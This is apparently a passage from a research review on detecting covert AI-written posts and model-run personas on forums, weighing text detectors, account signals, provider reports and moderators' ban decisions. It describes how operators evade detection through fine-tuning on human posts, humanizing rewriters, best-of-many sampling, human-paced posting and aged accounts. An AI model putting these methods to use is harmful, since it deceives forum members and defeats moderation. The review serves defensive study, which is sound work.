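Better models haven't made plainly prompted text harder for these detectors to recognise. The detectors' makers may have trained them on text from newer models, or newer chatbots may write in a style just as recognisable as that of older ones. Giving the models examples of the writing they had to imitate did make their text harder to recognise.

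The imitated blog posts are the closest to forum writing, and Pangram and GPTZero still caught about 95% of them. But a 500-word passage is more than twice as long as the median Zurich comment, and Epoch AI didn't test shorter passages or ordinary people's writing.

Operators can also run AI text through a rewriting service advertised as making it sound human. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text from one such service. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre, whereas GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The detectors' rankings on unaltered text are therefore a poor guide to how well they detect text that someone has tried to disguise.

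### One-sentence replies

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested text much closer to ordinary social media conversation. They took real replies from X, Bluesky and r/politics on Reddit, and asked nine models to write a one-sentence reply to each of the same messages in the style of the user who had replied. All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

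For each test, the researchers trained a classifier on a balanced mix of human and AI replies, then measured its accuracy on replies it had not seen. At first, the models had only a description of the user, and the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform.

The researchers then tried to make the replies more human:

- Examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
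- Relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by a further 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning had mixed effects, and made some models easier to detect.
- Generating 20 replies and choosing the one that looked most human usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

After all this, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time, even though each reply was only a sentence long. Readers in the Collective Turing Test, who saw whole threads, were right 61% of the time.

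Some of the remaining clues, such as average word length, would be hard for a reader to notice in one reply. Others concern tone. A reply's toxicity, as scored by a program that measures hostile language, remained one of the most useful clues on X and Reddit. Words expressing positive or negative emotion also still separated some models from people.

#### What a moderator could do with this

Pagan and colleagues' classifier had trained on thousands of replies by the same model it was judging, with the same instructions and on the same platform. A moderator doesn't know which model a covert operator uses and has no labelled collection of its output. The 70% to 80% result is therefore better read as evidence that AI replies still differ from human ones than as an estimate of how many a forum could catch.

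The accuracy is also too low for judging single replies. A classifier with 75% accuracy would wrongly flag a quarter of human replies if it misjudged human and model text at the same rate.

Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies that were hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This matters to social scientists who want to simulate particular people, but it should matter little to a covert operator, who only needs a plausible reply.

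#### Does size matter?

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more human-like than the small models. The hardest models to detect were those without instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. This suggests that the recognisable "chatbot" style comes largely from that training.

However, one large model is weak evidence for a general rule about size, and this one was far from the most capable available even in 2025. In their study of tweets, Dawkins and colleagues included larger commercial models and got a different result after fine-tuning them.

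### Models fine-tuned on people's posts

Dawkins and colleagues tried to imitate what a moderately skilled operator might do. They collected 11,000 tweets from before March 2022 on 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion, and summarised the topic and opinion of each. Models then wrote new tweets expressing the same opinions. Some models were ordinary versions, and others had been fine-tuned on unrelated human tweets for at most $26 per model.

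The researchers tested detectors on each set of AI tweets and an equal number of human tweets. One detector was a classifier they had trained on tweets from the same model that wrote the set. Another was the 2025 commercial version of GPTZero.

| Model that wrote the tweets | Trained classifier, before fine-tuning | Trained classifier, after fine-tuning | GPTZero, before fine-tuning | GPTZero, after fine-tuning |
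|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

The classifier lost up to 28 points, even though it had trained on output from the model it was meant to detect. GPTZero's score fell to chance, which is also what a detector would score by labeling every tweet human.

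People did no better than the software. When Dawkins and colleagues had 250 online workers judge tweets by GPT-4o, the workers were 61.2% accurate on tweets from the ordinary version and 53.9% on those from the fine-tuned one.

In this study, model size affected detection only after fine-tuning. The trained classifier detected the ordinary GPT-4o as easily as the smallest Llama, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o was the hardest of the four to detect. A plausible explanation is that a larger model is better at copying whatever style it is trained on, whether that is an assistant's style or that of people writing tweets. If so, better models would help covert operators mainly when the operators fine-tune them on human writing.

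Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mixed effects, which seems to conflict with this. But they fine-tuned small models whose instructions already included examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts, so fine-tuning had less room to help. In both studies, a classifier with ideal training scored between 70% and 85% on short posts.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found a similar pattern with a newer open model, Qwen3 8B. They trained classifiers to sort replies on X by whether a human, the ordinary model or a fine-tuned version wrote them. The best classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.70 for English and 0.73 for German, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. The ordinary model's replies were the easiest to recognise.

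#### Training a detector without the operator's model

Dawkins and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on a different model from the one it had to detect. After training on tweets by the ordinary GPT-4o, it was right only 50.5% of the time when tested on the fine-tuned version. Collecting typical chatbot output therefore does little to prepare a defender for an operator who fine-tunes a model.

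A classifier trained on tweets by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B did much better. When tested on the fine-tuned GPT-4o, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a classifier trained on that model. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible when the operator keeps the model private. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because most of the classifier's small advantage over guessing carried over from one company's model to another's.

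However, both models had learned from the same collection of tweets and received the same prompts. A forum could try to create similar conditions by fine-tuning an imitator on its members' posts and training a classifier on the result. Even if that worked as well as it did here, it would be right only two times out of three on a balanced test, which is far too unreliable for judging a single post.

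Tweets are an especially difficult case. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on platforms with longer posts, such as Reddit.

### A limit that applies to every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the overlap between human and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures the difference between human and model writing. Every possible text has a probability that a person would write it and a probability that the model would. TV is half the sum of the gaps between these two probabilities across all texts. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

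For any rule that flags texts, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.4 and a forum accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can exceed 41% recall. If TV is 0.1, the maximum is 11%.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. Recall can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, so the curve can never enter a triangle in the top left corner of the square. Two sides of that triangle have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives

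AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.4, the limit is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. For TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is hardly better than guessing.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show how large TV is for any real model, and nobody can calculate it directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, which would make detection harder. Their evidence came from artificial three-token sequences and from the four sizes of GPT-2. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups.

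The assumption that better models are harder to detect is doubtful for chatbots. GPT-2 was trained only to continue human text, so a better version imitated that text more closely. Companies train today's chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which can make their writing less like people's. Pagan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models without instruction tuning were the hardest to detect.

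The rule about recall also gives a lower bound on TV, which must be at least a detector's recall minus its false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every plainly prompted passage and flagged no human ones, so TV must be close to 1 for 500-word texts of those kinds, and the theorem barely limits how well they can be detected.

For the tweets by the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the trained classifier was 71.6% accurate on a balanced test. Its recall was therefore about 43 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, so TV was at least about 0.43. A TV of 0.43 would limit AUROC to 0.84, but the true limit may be higher because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

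These figures also apply only to a single text of a given length. In response to Sadasivan and colleagues, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that several samples from the same source can make detection possible even when human and machine writing overlap heavily. This is a reason to look at an account's history.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of writers. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction passages but 1% of the blog posts and scientific passages. Most concern has been about writers whose first language isn't English.

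#### Non-native writers

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English test essays by Chinese students. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

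*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* attributes the result to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their texts more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the students' vocabulary with words a native speaker might use, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays. Simplifying the American essays caused the detectors to flag more of them.

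Later research gives a more complicated picture. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using texts from 2018 to 2022 to measure false positives. The rates ranged from 0% to 100%:

| Detector | Original manuscript wrongly flagged | After editing by a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple predictability score | 99.8% | 99.9% |
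| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing reduced the number of manuscripts wrongly flagged by MAGE but increased the number wrongly flagged by Fast-DetectGPT. An unpolished style therefore doesn't explain all the false positives, and sounding more like a native speaker doesn't guarantee that a writer will avoid them.

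Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native writers, so their results don't show that any of these detectors is biased. A detector that flags nearly everything probably has a badly chosen threshold and would be just as wrong about native writers. They also didn't test commercial detectors, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

Detectors built for a particular purpose can do much better. Jiang, a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE admissions exam, helped develop detectors for that exam's essays and reports an accuracy close to 100%. Both native and non-native English speakers take the GRE, so with accuracy that high, frequent false positives are unlikely in either group. The detectors had the advantage of judging a familiar type of essay, written in answer to known questions.

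Text length may also affect how often detectors wrongly flag non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported a significantly higher false positive rate for these writers only on texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that. No independent test seems to have compared current commercial detectors' results on short, informal posts by native and non-native writers.

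#### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that others mistake their writing for a chatbot's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* is the most direct test of whether software makes the same mistake. The detector it used flagged slightly more posts from subreddits for autistic people than from general ones. But the posts from the autistic subreddits were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words.

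The software still flagged more of the posts by likely autistic writers, 1.7% compared with 1.2% for the others, or about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. After allowing for other features of the posts, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the likely autistic group.

Predictability doesn't explain the difference. Posts from the likely autistic group had slightly higher perplexity than the others, which should have made the detector less likely to flag them.

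These numbers may not apply to current products, because the researchers used the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. They also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted. The study is a reason to test modern detectors for the same bias, but it doesn't show whether they have it.

The old detector flagged under 2% of these Reddit posts, but 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts and about 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages at a threshold of 0.5. The difference seems too large for the type of writing alone to explain. The researchers may have used different versions of the detector, or some may have read its "real" and "fake" scores the wrong way round. A moderator who downloads a free detector could easily misread the scores too, and should first test it on a few hundred old posts that people definitely wrote.

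#### Other languages

Communities that don't write in English have fewer options. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and, on average, gave human texts higher AI scores than machine-written ones. A classifier the researchers trained on Kazakh texts was much better at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.984 on text from models not represented in its training data, but its threshold was still badly set.

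## Evidence from an account's history, timing and connections

A short comment contains little evidence for a text classifier to use, but most accounts post many comments. An investigator can combine the weak evidence from each one, and can also look at when the account was created, when it posts and which other accounts it resembles. This exposes many operators who run accounts in bulk, but it works much less well against a patient operator with a single account.

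### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a test flags 70% of AI-written posts and 30% of human ones, and 1% of a forum's accounts are covert participants. Before anyone runs the test, the odds that a given account is covert are 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies those odds by 70/30, or 7/3. After ten flags in a row, the odds are

(1/99) × (7/3)^10 ≈ 48,

or 48 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. A test that is nearly useless on one post seems to have settled the case.

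A moderator who counts only the flagged posts will overestimate the probability that an account is covert, because each post that passes the test multiplies the odds by 30/70 and so cancels one flag. A covert account would get ten flags in a row only about 3% of the time. Seven flags and three passes would be more typical, and they raise the probability to just 23%. The typical covert account would need about 25 posts to reach odds of 48 to 1.

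Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues work out the general theory in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, using a Twitter account with many posts as their example. For an ideal detector to reach a given AUROC, the number of posts must grow at least in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)).

If a better model halves the total variation (TV) distance between its writing and people's, the detector needs four times as many posts. Raising the detector's AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 takes twice as many posts. Given enough posts, an ideal detector can identify any model that doesn't write exactly as people do. But the ideal detector knows how likely people and the model each are to write any given text, which no real detector knows.

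Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a simple classifier on real passages. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. This gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent passage should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Some of the gain may have come from how the researchers built the pairs, for example if the same passage appeared in both training and test pairs.

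#### Why ten flags can be worth less than one

Multiplying the odds assumes that the test's errors on different posts are independent. But one person's posts share a vocabulary and style, so a test that wrongly flags one of a formal writer's posts will probably wrongly flag others.

Suppose a forum has 100 covert participants and 9,900 human members. The test mistakes the writing style of 5% of the humans for AI and flags 90% of their posts, while it flags about 27% of the other humans' posts. The average false positive rate is still 30%.

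| | Mistakes unrelated | 5% of people write in a style that misleads the test |
|---|---|---|
| Covert accounts with ten flags in a row | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Human members with ten flags in a row | 0.06 | 173 |
| Chance that such an account is covert | 98% | 1.6% |

A single flag on a random post would have given a probability of 2.3%, so the run of ten flags is slightly weaker evidence than one flag. Posts by the same covert account may also resemble each other, in which case more of the covert accounts would get ten flags. But at most 70 of the 100 could, which would raise the probability to 29%, still far below 98%.

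Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers posts that depend on each other. Detection remains possible, but it requires more posts as the dependence gets stronger. This offers a forum limited reassurance because the theorem compares the model with human writing in general, while a moderator has to distinguish it from one particular person, whose style may be much closer to the model's than the average member's is.

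A member's old posts can reveal some false positives. If the test also flags their comments from 2019, it probably misclassifies their style, and new flags are weak evidence. A sudden change of style is more informative, though it could also mean the member has started polishing posts with ChatGPT.

### Signals beyond the text

A moderator learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another flag, because a formal writing style can draw repeated flags but doesn't make an account new or cause it to contradict itself. As an invented example, suppose a run of flags multiplies the odds that an account is a covert participant by 5, and contradictory life stories are 20 times as common among covert participants as among people. At a base rate of 1%, the flags alone give a probability of about 5%, and the contradictions alone about 17%. If the two are unrelated, together they give about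 50%.

| Signal | Who can see it | Value when a model varies the text and a person paces the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory life stories | Anyone who can read the account's history | Useful unless the operator keeps the persona consistent |
| Posting rhythm | Members see when posts appear; the platform sees all activity | Mostly lost |
| Account age and reputation | Usually everyone | Fades as the account gets older |
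| Shared devices and connections | The platform | Useful if one operator runs several accounts |
| Accounts acting together | Members see part of it; the platform sees most of it | Useful if the accounts support each other |

#### Life stories

The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView should have been vulnerable to a check for contradictions in their life stories. The 13 that survived Reddit's bans probably posted about 90 to 140 comments each. If 43% of those contained an invented identity or experience, as in the whole archive, each account made roughly 40 to 60 such claims. The researchers don't mention showing the models an account's earlier comments when they describe their method, so contradictions seem likely.

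Contradictions don't prove that a model is writing, because people lie, joke, change jobs and share accounts with their partners. A consistent account could still be run by a model. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) describes a closed simulation of a social network in which model-run accounts have a memory as well as a persona.

#### Rhythm and age

The GPT-3 account on r/AskReddit was exposed because it posted long answers within seconds. Timing still reveals accounts whose operators don't slow their software down. According to Dataconomy, posting frequency is one of the signals Reddit uses to choose which accounts to ask for proof that a human runs them.

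But software can imitate human timing, as the accounts in BotVerse do, and the bots in the DartPost experiment had learned when not to post. If a person decides when each post goes up, the timing is human and can't reveal that a language model wrote the text.

Account age is harder to imitate. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, note that a language model can easily rewrite an account's posts or suggest whom it should follow, but can't easily change its creation date or number of followers. An operator willing to wait can let an account age and gain followers, and can build up a reputation as some of the Zurich accounts did. A recent creation date is also a poor reason to suspect anyone, since genuine members start with new accounts too.

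#### Devices and groups

Only the platform can tell that 20 accounts with different names and writing styles log in from the same device. That evidence doesn't depend on what the accounts write, and it may explain why Reddit shadowbanned most of the Zurich accounts so early. But accounts can also share a connection innocently, because their owners belong to the same family, school or office.

Investigators can also detect groups of accounts by their behaviour. The 1,140 accounts in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* formed a dense network by following each other. The text detectors tested in the study could not reliably distinguish those accounts from people. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends looking for "k-cores", groups in which every account has links to at least k others in the group. Friends and fan clubs also form dense groups,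 so investigators still have to examine what the accounts are doing together.

A lone covert participant belongs to no such group and may not share a device with anyone. So the signals that depend least on writing quality are missing in the cases where the writing is hardest to judge.

### How account-level detectors perform in tests

Account-level detectors combine several of these signals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues, a team led by the University of Washington, built one from language models. They trained separate versions of ChatGPT on the profile data, posts and connections of 1,000 labelled Twitter accounts, then combined their classifications by vote. The combined detector was about 90% accurate on a collection of accounts from 2020 and 77% on a newer one. Without training on labelled accounts, ChatGPT was much worse.

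The team then had language models disguise the bots by rewriting their posts and changing whom they followed. This reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 30%, but the specially trained models lost only 2.3% on the rewritten posts. However, the bots were older Twitter bots, not personas that a language model had run from the start.

#### Simulated bots on Reddit

*Bot Sim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to the one a forum faces. The researchers collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users of six news subreddits. They then added 1,000 bots to a simulated copy of those subreddits. The bots ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and spread disinformation while also chatting about other news. The researchers modelled the bots' posting statistics on those of real users and let the model choose what to reply to.

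They then trained 11 existing detectors on part of this collection, called BotSim-24, and tested them on the rest.

| Evidence the detector used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.8% |
| Text and profile data | 67.6% |
| Profile data only, best of four detectors | 77.5% |
| Connections between accounts, best of five detectors | 89.9% |

Labeling every account human would have been about 66% accurate. The text-only detector was less accurate than that, and adding profile data to the text barely helped.

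The success of the detectors that used connections may not carry over to a live forum. All the human comments came from the real Reddit, where these bots had never existed, so no person could have replied to one. The detectors might simply have learned that people never reply to bots. On a live forum people do reply to them, and posters on r/ChangeMyView even awarded them deltas.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that methods that work on older bots do worse on BotSim-24. Most of the detectors did, but the best one scored slightly higher on BotSim-24 than on the 2020 Twitter collection, where it was 86.8% accurate.

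#### The best scores of 2026

Among the tests on language model bots published in 2026, the highest scores appear to belong to TRACE-Bot, the detector by Wang and Lin. It processes an account in four steps:

1. GPT-2 reads the text of the profile, such as the name and description, and turns it into a list of numbers.
2. The software writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, then measures how far a standard compression program can shrink it. A repetitive history shrinks more.
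3. Two text detectors score every post, and the software summarises the scores by their average, spread, extremes and the share above a threshold.
4. A small neural network combines all of this with figures such as the number of followers and gives a verdict.

Wang and Lin tested TRACE-Bot on BotSim-24 and on Fox8-23, which contains the 1,140 accounts of the Twitter botnet and an equal number of human accounts. They also measured its accuracy with only one kind of evidence.

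| Evidence | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text detectors' scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Nearly all of the detection performance came from the profile, and on BotSim-24 adding the other evidence made the result slightly worse. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 30,000 older Twitter accounts, where profile data was highly predictive and adding text and pictures helped very little.

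Profiles would probably be less revealing on a real forum. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from four earlier research collections, at least two of them from 2018 and 2019, while the researchers published the botnet in 2023. The profile data includes each account's creation date, so TRACE-Bot may partly have learned which collection an account came from. In BotSim-24, one model wrote all the bots' names and descriptions. Qiao and colleagues' detectors, which used only numbers from the profiles, never exceeded 77.5%, so the wording of the profiles may have revealed the bots.

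The last row of the table shows how well adding up evidence across posts worked in practice. The Fox8-23 bots had an average of 131 posts each. If mistakes on different posts were unrelated, even a test that flagged 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones would correctly classify about 87% of accounts with that many posts. TRACE-Bot reached 82% from text scores alone. Either the text detectors were barely better than guessing on these posts, or they kept making the same mistakes about the same accounts, or both.

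#### What 98% accuracy means on a forum

Wang and Lin's Fox8-23 figures fit a test on 228 bots and 228 people, in which TRACE-Bot caught 225 of the bots and wrongly flagged four of the people. That is a recall of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. If 1% of a forum's accounts were covert, 36% of the accounts it flagged would be. At a base rate of 0.2%, 10% would be. (The BotSim-24 result can't support the same calculation, because Wang and Lin list 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of Qiao and colleagues' numbers. It is unclear which group their precision and recall describe.)

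Even these figures depend on a forum having already identified hundreds of accounts by the same operator. Wang and Lin split each collection at random, so they trained TRACE-Bot on some members of a botnet and tested it on others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends harder tests, such as training on old data and testing on new, or training on X and testing on Mastodon. Detectors often fail such tests as the bots' personas change.

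Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they see only some of the links between accounts. Hirwa and colleagues' connection-based detector did worse than their simpler ones, and they had kept only 30,000 accounts from a collection of a million, which removed many of those links. A volunteer moderator who can see only one subreddit similarly misses links formed elsewhere.

### What model providers can see

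Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can observe a covert operation while its operators are preparing it. Forum members encounter 20 invented people one at a time, but the provider may find all 20 in a single customer's requests. Varying the text and posting slowly don't hide the connection from the provider, since the operator still has to tell the model whom to impersonate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each persona should comment on, like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, although none of their content went viral. Other users might have taken an account that ignored most posts and answered a few for a person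 with particular interests. Anthropic, which had the instructions behind those choices, banned the operators.

OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers a network that probably originated in China and posted on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. In some cases its operators had ChatGPT write both a post and the replies to it, so readers would have seen what looked like a small discussion among strangers. The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the network's public behaviour closely matched this review, which a forum could not have obtained by studying posts.

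Outsiders can't fully check either company's account, and the reports cover only the operations the companies found among their own customers. A provider may also struggle to recognize a small operation, since a request for an angry comment in the voice of a retired teacher could come from a novelist. When a provider bans a customer, the customer's forum accounts remain active unless somebody tells the platform.

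### Digg and the flood of new accounts

Digg is the clearest case of a community that blamed its closure on automated accounts. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that the company had prepared for them by planning to combine several signs of authentic participation, and possibly to ask members of some communities to prove they owned a product before posting about it.

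Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers noticed within hours of the launch that Google still gave weight to links from the site. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts over two months, using its own tools and those of outside vendors. Mezzell wrote that these measures were not enough and that Digg could no longer trust its votes, comments or engagement.

Account evidence is particularly hard to use on a new site. Nearly every member has recently joined, so account age doesn't help identify language models, and there is little history in which to find contradictions or changes of style. Reddit, by contrast, has two decades of ordinary behaviour to compare a newcomer with.

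Mezzell's letter is a company's explanation of its own failure. Mezzell also writes that presenting Digg as an alternative to established sites was not imaginative enough, so bots may not have been the only reason for the closure. The letter doesn't show how many of the banned accounts used language models or how many were people. It is good evidence that bulk automation can overwhelm a small company's defences, but it provides little evidence of whether Digg could have found one well-run persona.

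### Reddit's enforcement in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Reddit announced that it was using language models to find coordinated fake behaviour that its older systems had missed. It also said that it examines signals when an account is created, to stop some operators before they post. One target was stealth marketing. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) explains that brands plant recommendations on Reddit, hoping that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinions.

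Besides the 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, Reddit said it was cancelling close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Both outlets report that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026, but The Star compares this with the same quarter a year earlier, and Engadget with the previous three months. A 20% fall would be considerably more impressive over three months than over a year.

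In either case, Reddit is measuring its own work, and its total excludes covert participants it never detects. Reddit attributes the increase in the spam it catches to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam. That may be right, but outsiders cannot check this. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has also acknowledged that automated content has become harder to tell from human content, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*.

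The founder of ReachLLM, a marketing company that places content on Reddit, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of those posts. Reddit's enforcement evidently has an effect, but it can come after ChatGPT has already cited a post.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, by the company's count. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* reports on planted marketing in a subreddit about health interventions and self-experimentation. The moderators there said that much of the job had become "pattern recognition", and that they had to avoid penalising genuine users. Marketing campaigns have to keep mentioning a product, which gives moderators a pattern to recognise.

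A single persona used only to join in, or to argue for an opinion now and then, may offer no such evidence. If it posts once a day, the hypothetical test that flags 70% of AI posts and 30% of human ones would typically need 25 days to reach odds of 48 to 1 that the account is AI, even if the test's mistakes were unrelated to each other. By then the account would have taken part in up to 25 discussions. Reddit's figures don't separate such accounts from bulk spam, so they could show a large fall in spam even if the number of these accounts hadn't changed.

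Independent figures don't yet fill the gap. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the AI-generated share of Reddit's content at around 5%, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators. The 5% is close to Pangram's 4.4%. Moderation is a plausible reason for the difference, but people also use LinkedIn largely to promote themselves, which may make them more willing to post AI text under their own names. Like Pangram's figure, Gilbert's is a share of text, not of accounts.

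## Deciding whether to remove a suspected account

A moderator who has read the reports, run a classifier and checked an account's history can still only estimate the probability that the account is a covert language model. Whether that probability justifies a ban depends on how rare such accounts are, and on how much harm is done by banning a human or by leaving a language model active.

### What a false positive rate means for bans

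If 100 of a community's 10,000 accounts are covert participants, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 human members. Its precision is 90 ÷ 189, or 48%, so banning every flagged account would remove more people than covert participants.

| False positive rate | Covert participants flagged | Human members flagged | Precision | Precision if only 20 accounts are covert |
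|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 64% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 3% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, automatic bans would expel one in 20 genuine members. With a rate of 0.1% they look more defensible, but whether 90% precision is enough depends on how the community weighs wrongful bans against missed covert participants. Suppose it considers one wrongful ban as bad as leaving nine covert participants in place. A ban then does more good than harm only if the chance that the account is covert exceeds 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. The best test in the table barely exceeds this threshold, and would fall below it if covert participants were rarer than assumed.

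A forum also needs to know the false alarm rate per account, but the makers of text classifiers advertise the rate per text. Pangram claims one false alarm in 10,000 texts. If a forum scored 100 posts by each member and banned anyone with even one flagged post, it would ban about 1% of its human members, assuming the errors were independent.

Automatic bans therefore make sense only for evidence that people almost never produce. For anything weaker, a person can review the flagged account before it is banned. Suppose the reviewer clears 90% of the 99 flagged humans and confirms 80% of the 90 covert participants. The community then bans 72 covert participants and about 10 humans, so 88% of its bans are correct. A reviewer who distrusts the same formal style as the software will clear far fewer humans. Reviewing all 189 accounts at ten minutes each would take more than 31 hours.

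### How moderators decide

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in summer 2023, all from subreddits that restrict AI content. Suspicion often began with the wording of a post, and 12 moderators mentioned telltale phrases or patterns. Seven shared the work of spotting AI text with ordinary members.

Six moderators then checked the account itself for warning signs, such as a sudden change in writing style. Four compared the post with how regulars in that community write, and four looked for factual errors. A moderator of r/museum, for example, would be suspicious of a post that mentioned a 16th-century French academic painter nobody had heard of.

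The moderators did not consider detection software reliable enough to decide a case, though six of them pasted posts into it. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said one tool had flagged every poem as AI. Moderators of r/ChangeMyView combined several kinds of evidence and always tried to talk to the user.

Reviewing a suspected account takes time because AI text tends to be long and moderators have to read it to the end, while the person posting it may have spent seconds on it. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watched an account for a while because they did not want to ban someone who had not used ChatGPT. Waiting gives moderators more evidence but lets the account keep posting.

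Most of the moderators were confident that their methods worked, and Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman found it worrying that these moderators seemed unaware of possible bias. The tests of individual readers showed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when people get no feedback. The researchers rated the concern of both r/ChangeMyView moderators they interviewed as low. The Zurich experiment began in that community a little over a year later.

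Most subreddits have no specific rule about AI for moderators to enforce. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the published rules of the same 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with AI rules more than doubled, but only to 1.2% of the total. Among the largest 1% of subreddits in 2024, 17% had such rules. Moderators without such a rule can still remove AI posts under broader ones, such as those against plagiarism or spam.

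#### Screening newcomers

*Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) reports interviews with moderators of a Bangladeshi higher-education Facebook group, who check suspected fake accounts one profile at a time. They wanted to flag and decline many accounts at once, but did not want the platform to decide for them.

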